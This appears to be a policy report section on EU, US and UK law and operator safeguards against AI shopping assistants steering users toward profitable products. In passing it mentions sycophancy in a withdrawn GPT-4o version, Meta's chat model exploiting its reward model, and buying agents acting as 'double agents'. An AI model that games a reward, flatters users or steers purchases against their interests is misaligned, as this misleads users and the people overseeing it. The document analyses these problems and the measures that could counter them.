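The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to consumer protection, and to pay for independent audits. These duties begin four months after designation, so ChatGPT's start at the end of December 2026. They apply even if no one paid for a recommendation or intended to steer it, and they are the best existing way to get the internal evidence that outside tests miss.

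The act also requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. This protects against a system that learns what a particular user can be persuaded to buy, but not against ranking by commission, because an operator can put the headphones that earn it the most first without knowing anything about the user.

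The Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing, which means ranking one's own products and services above similar ones from others. Its definition of ranking mentions virtual assistants and applies even when a service gives only one result, so the wording fits an assistant that recommends a single product. But the ban binds only companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for the services named in the designation. The first designations, in 2023, included Google Search but no virtual assistant. Google's AI Mode probably falls under the ban as part of Google Search, while an independent assistant would need its own designation. Even then, an operator that favoured merchants that paid it commission would not be favouring its own products.

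### The Google Shopping case

The main precedent is a case about Google's price comparison service, which competed with independent comparison sites. Google's general search algorithms demoted pages with features common on those sites, such as little original content. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average on the fourth page of results. Google did not apply these demotions to its own service, whose offers appeared at or near the top in a box with pictures and prices. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position in search and fined it €2.42 billion.

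The Commission relied heavily on evidence about clicks, including data on about 1.7 billion searches. The ten results on the first page drew about 95 percent of clicks on unpaid results, while the first result on the second page drew about 1 percent. Relevance could explain some of that gap, but the Commission also had evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. In the United Kingdom, traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold, while some competitors suddenly lost 85 percent of theirs.

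Google replied that both changes improved its results because the algorithms demoted pages of little use and the box showed people products they wanted to see. In 2021 the EU's General Court accepted that the changes could have improved the service, but rejected this as a justification for treating competitors differently. A competing site could never appear in the box in the same way, however relevant it was, so Google was favouring its own service rather than simply the better result.

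Google also argued that the Commission should have worked out what would have happened without the abuse. The General Court held that the only valid comparison was a search page with neither the demotions nor the special box, because the two had worked together. A similar choice of baseline would arise if an assistant left one product out of the candidate set and gave a competing product a large picture.

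The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024. It added that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own products. Whether it does depends on the circumstances, which here included how much traffic Google controlled and how hard it was for the comparison sites to replace that traffic.

The case shows that a company can be liable for the effects of a general algorithm even if no seller paid for a place and no engineer named a competitor. It is only a partial precedent for uninstructed steering, because the demotions came from general criteria but a rule exempted Google's own service by name. The case also depended on Google's dominance and on result pages that anyone could inspect, whereas outsiders can't see an assistant's candidate set.

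To comply, Google let other comparison services bid for places in the box and made its own service bid as a separate business. This gave competitors access, but the places still depended partly on what bidders would pay Google, so treating sellers equally does not guarantee an order that suits buyers.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would replace the 2005 directive and keep its main bans. As the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the rules would apply directly in every member state, which would let the Commission enforce them itself in some cases. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

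Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms, not search engines, and leaves out practices that consumer law covers. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. The draft also lists specific designs that would always be unfair, such as making people feel that the highlighted option is their only choice.

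This wording is useful against steering because an authority would have to show only a likely effect. A "buy" button that won an A/B test could break the rule even if its designer wanted to help people with small phones. The ban applies to how traders design and operate interfaces, so it fits screen layout better than retrieval. A weight on predicted conversion may not count as part of an interface.

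Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would govern software that makes purchases for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the definition of such software could include simple rule-based tools and would apply even if the user approves every purchase. On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a price limit), or none. Before asking for approval, the software would have to state the price and the seller's identity.

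Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission cites, says that an information duty in these articles is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he describes buying agents as a gap left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The confirmation rules would help prevent unwanted purchases but would do less to prevent steering. A user who approves a $140 pair of headphones after seeing the price and the shop still doesn't know whether the agent missed a better pair. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents.

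The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the act's text, and the act would apply a year after entering into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030.

### Deceptive rankings in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choice. In 2002 its staff advised search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones, and they wrote again in 2013 because the labels had become harder to notice. The 2013 letters cover any form of search. For voice search, for example, the staff advised companies to make spoken disclosures that people can hear and understand. The letters also class results as advertising if they depend even partly on third-party payments.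 They are guidance, not law, and they don't cover a ranking that favours profitable products without such payments.

In 2020, the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC, the site called its information objective and told readers that compensation did not affect its rankings, while selling higher positions to lenders. The deception was in making these claims, and the payments were evidence that they were false. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000.

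Deception law makes promises such as answer independence legally important. If ad revenue influenced ChatGPT's answers while OpenAI denied it, the FTC could bring a case without showing that an advertiser had bought a place in an answer. The case would be weaker if managers had only used revenue to help choose between versions of ChatGPT, since OpenAI could argue that its promise covered only advertisers' influence. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

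The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to very many people can count as substantial injury. The FTC wouldn't have to show a payment or a false claim, but it would still have to prove the injury.

Britain's competition authority addressed AI agents more directly in guidance published on 9 March 2026. Under the guidance, consumer law applies to what a company's AI agents do just as it applies to the company's other conduct, according to Black, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The law firm Reed Smith reports that regulators are concerned about designs that raise conversion rates at users' expense, and that companies can be fined up to 10 percent of global turnover.

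### Keeping revenue data out of ranking

Operators can prevent some steering without waiting for a regulator, for example by keeping revenue data out of retrieval and ranking systems. This limits what the systems can learn to favour, but it does not affect the screen layout or managers' decisions about which version of the assistant to approve.

The main objection to strict separation is that it discards useful information. Purchase data can improve the order of results for users as well as for the company, as the analyses of Expedia's rankings suggest. In decision theory, someone who uses free information correctly can't do worse on average by having it. Removing purchase data therefore helps users only if the operator would otherwise have used it badly.

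The objection is much stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Commission rates are a poor guide to whether headphones will suit a buyer, so users lose almost nothing when they are left out. Returns and complaints are useful and should stay. Purchases are a harder case, because they partly reflect earlier rankings. An operator could keep them but weight them by how well they predict buyers' later satisfaction. This takes longer, since the team has to wait for buyers' reports.

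A ranking system's training objective also matters more than its list of inputs. If commissions are a percentage of the price, a system trained to maximise revenue can learn to favour expensive headphones without receiving the commission rates. Removing the rates from its inputs would therefore change very little, although it would look like a safeguard.

### User-benefit vetoes and ad-free groups

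Separation can't stop objective drift if managers still choose versions by revenue. To stop it, an operator needs a measure of user benefit that can block a launch. The table shows how much this could help in the earlier example of small approvals, where a team proposed 40 changes whose effects on revenue and user benefit had a correlation of −0.5. It compares the original approval rule with three kinds of veto. Changes in revenue and user benefit are again in standard deviations of a single change's effect, and "noisy" means the errors in measuring user benefit are as large as the real differences.

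| Launch rule | Changes launched | Total change in revenue | Total change in user benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rises | 20 | +16 | −8 |
| Revenue rises and user benefit does not fall | 7 | +4 | +4 |
| The same, with a noisy measure of benefit | 8 | +5 | +2 |
| Revenue rises and there is no statistically significant fall in a noisy measure of benefit | 16 | +12 | −3 |

A strict veto turns a loss for users into a gain, but it costs the operator three quarters of the extra revenue. The last rule is more attractive to a company because it blocks only changes whose harm to users is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It lets through many changes that hurt users slightly, and the harm adds up. A company could therefore have a safeguard that sometimes blocks launches and still make its assistant worse for users.

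After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. A veto against commercial steering could work the same way, but choosing a measure for it is difficult. Returns reveal some bad purchases, but not cases where a buyer overlooked a better product. Survey results depend on who replies. If teams know which measure can block a launch, they may also learn to satisfy it without helping users, as Meta's chat model once learned to exploit its reward model. Changing the measures from time to time and having a separate team run them would reduce this risk but slow launches.

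An ad-free comparison group would cost OpenAI little. In August, the company was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. If that came from half a billion people, each brought in about $2 a year, so keeping 100,000 of them free of ads would cost about $200,000 a year. The cost would be higher in the United States, where advertisers probably pay more per user, but still small for OpenAI. Comparing a group that large with users who see ads could reveal even small effects of ads on what people buy, but not drift in the model, because both groups use the same one.

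### Publishing factors and labelling answers

When an operator publishes its ranking factors, outsiders can more easily notice a commercial one. For example, OpenAI's brief statement about Instant Checkout revealed that checkout could affect the order of merchants. But sellers also learn what to exploit, such as a popularity score they can inflate. A list of factors without weights is less useful to those sellers, but also to everyone else, since whether a factor does harm can depend on its weight.

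Wen and colleagues want regulators to require a description of the whole process, including which sources are eligible, how the system filters them, and how it chooses what to cite. For users, they suggest a short "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows evidence from a separate search. Assistants already cite sources, but only ones that passed the filter, so a user can check the case for the recommended headphones without learning which other pairs the search removed. Of the measures for users discussed here, only the separate search directly addresses retrieval. It would add computing costs, and it would need a different index or scoring method to avoid repeating the same bias.

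Users would need to know that some variation between searches is normal and not by itself a sign of steering. In a small test, Wen and colleagues asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, then asked reworded versions. For every question, the rewording changed which websites the Gemini models cited.

Wen and colleagues also propose labeling an answer when the assistant has read a commercially connected source or cited one in support of an important claim. Software would identify these sources by clear signals, such as links that earn the publisher a commission, code that marks a link as sponsored, or data about who funded a page. The labels would mainly address influence from sellers and publishers. They would not reveal an operator's own interest in the order of results, because the source pages contain no sign of it.

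Critics of automatic labels argue that they would be unreliable and would reduce trust in accurate content. Suppose that 10 percent of answers rest on a commercial connection, and that software correctly classifies 90 percent of the answers with a connection and 90 percent of those without one. Out of 1,000 answers, it would label 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so half the labels would be false. Wen and colleagues would accept more missed cases to get fewer false labels. If the software flagged only 60 percent of connected answers but wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others, it would produce 60 correct labels and 9 wrong ones.

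Even correct labels could become too common to be useful, since many honest product reviews contain links that earn a commission. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest adding a note to the labels that a commercial connection doesn't mean the information is wrong, and testing labels in experiments before using them widely. Salvi and colleagues' result with "Sponsored" labels suggests that labels would have only a modest effect on what people choose.

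Sellers that hide their connections would also escape a label based on visible signals. To discourage this, Wen and colleagues propose that assistants demote or exclude sources caught using undisclosed promotion. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in chatbots' recommendations with moderate accuracy, so it might help find cases for people to review. Automatic penalties would require higher accuracy, because honest publishers would lose traffic over false alarms.

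### Rewriting queries to counter a biased source

Users can sometimes counter a commercial bias by changing what they ask for. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) describes a search for headsets on an unnamed shopping site. The top results cost between $24.99 and $39.95. Sorting by price brought up a charging cord, earbuds and cables, and headphones didn't outnumber accessories until the seventh page. Setting a maximum price of $19 instead shifted the results towards cheaper headphones. Most results on the first page were within the limit, although the second cost $21.

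A site that expects users to understate their budgets to offset its bias may treat a $19 limit as a higher one, which gives users a reason to state an even lower one. Aryal and colleagues use game theory to work out when this process settles on a request that still influences the results.

In their simplest example, a site has two pairs of headphones and earns an extra commission, c, if it lists the more expensive pair first. If that disappoints the user, the site also suffers a loss, L, perhaps because the user shops elsewhere next time. When a user asks to see the cheaper pair first, the site gains c − L by ignoring the request and zero by following it. If the extra commission is $4 and the expected loss is $6, the site does better by following the request, so asking it to sort by price works. If the loss is only $3, the site gains $1 by ignoring the request, however the user words it.

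This also shows that competition protects users more when they can easily leave a site, and less when they don't notice a bad result, because L is then close to zero.

Aryal and colleagues assume that the user knows how much the site gains from each outcome, but users of an assistant rarely know this. They also prove that finding the most informative query is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case quickly, though they offer efficient methods for some common cases. Software working for the user could apply such methods, but an ordinary shopper is limited to simpler tactics, such as asking for a neutral table with the cheapest acceptable option, which worked well against sponsor instructions.

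Rewriting a request can exclude good options. A user who claims a limit of $120 to offset a bias towards expensive headphones may miss the best pair, which costs $140. Asking for everything and filtering it independently avoids that problem, but sites limit how many products they return, and few people have time to sort through thousands. An agent can do more of this work, especially if it follows a procedure like the one in *CAVEAT*, which makes it check its coverage before buying.
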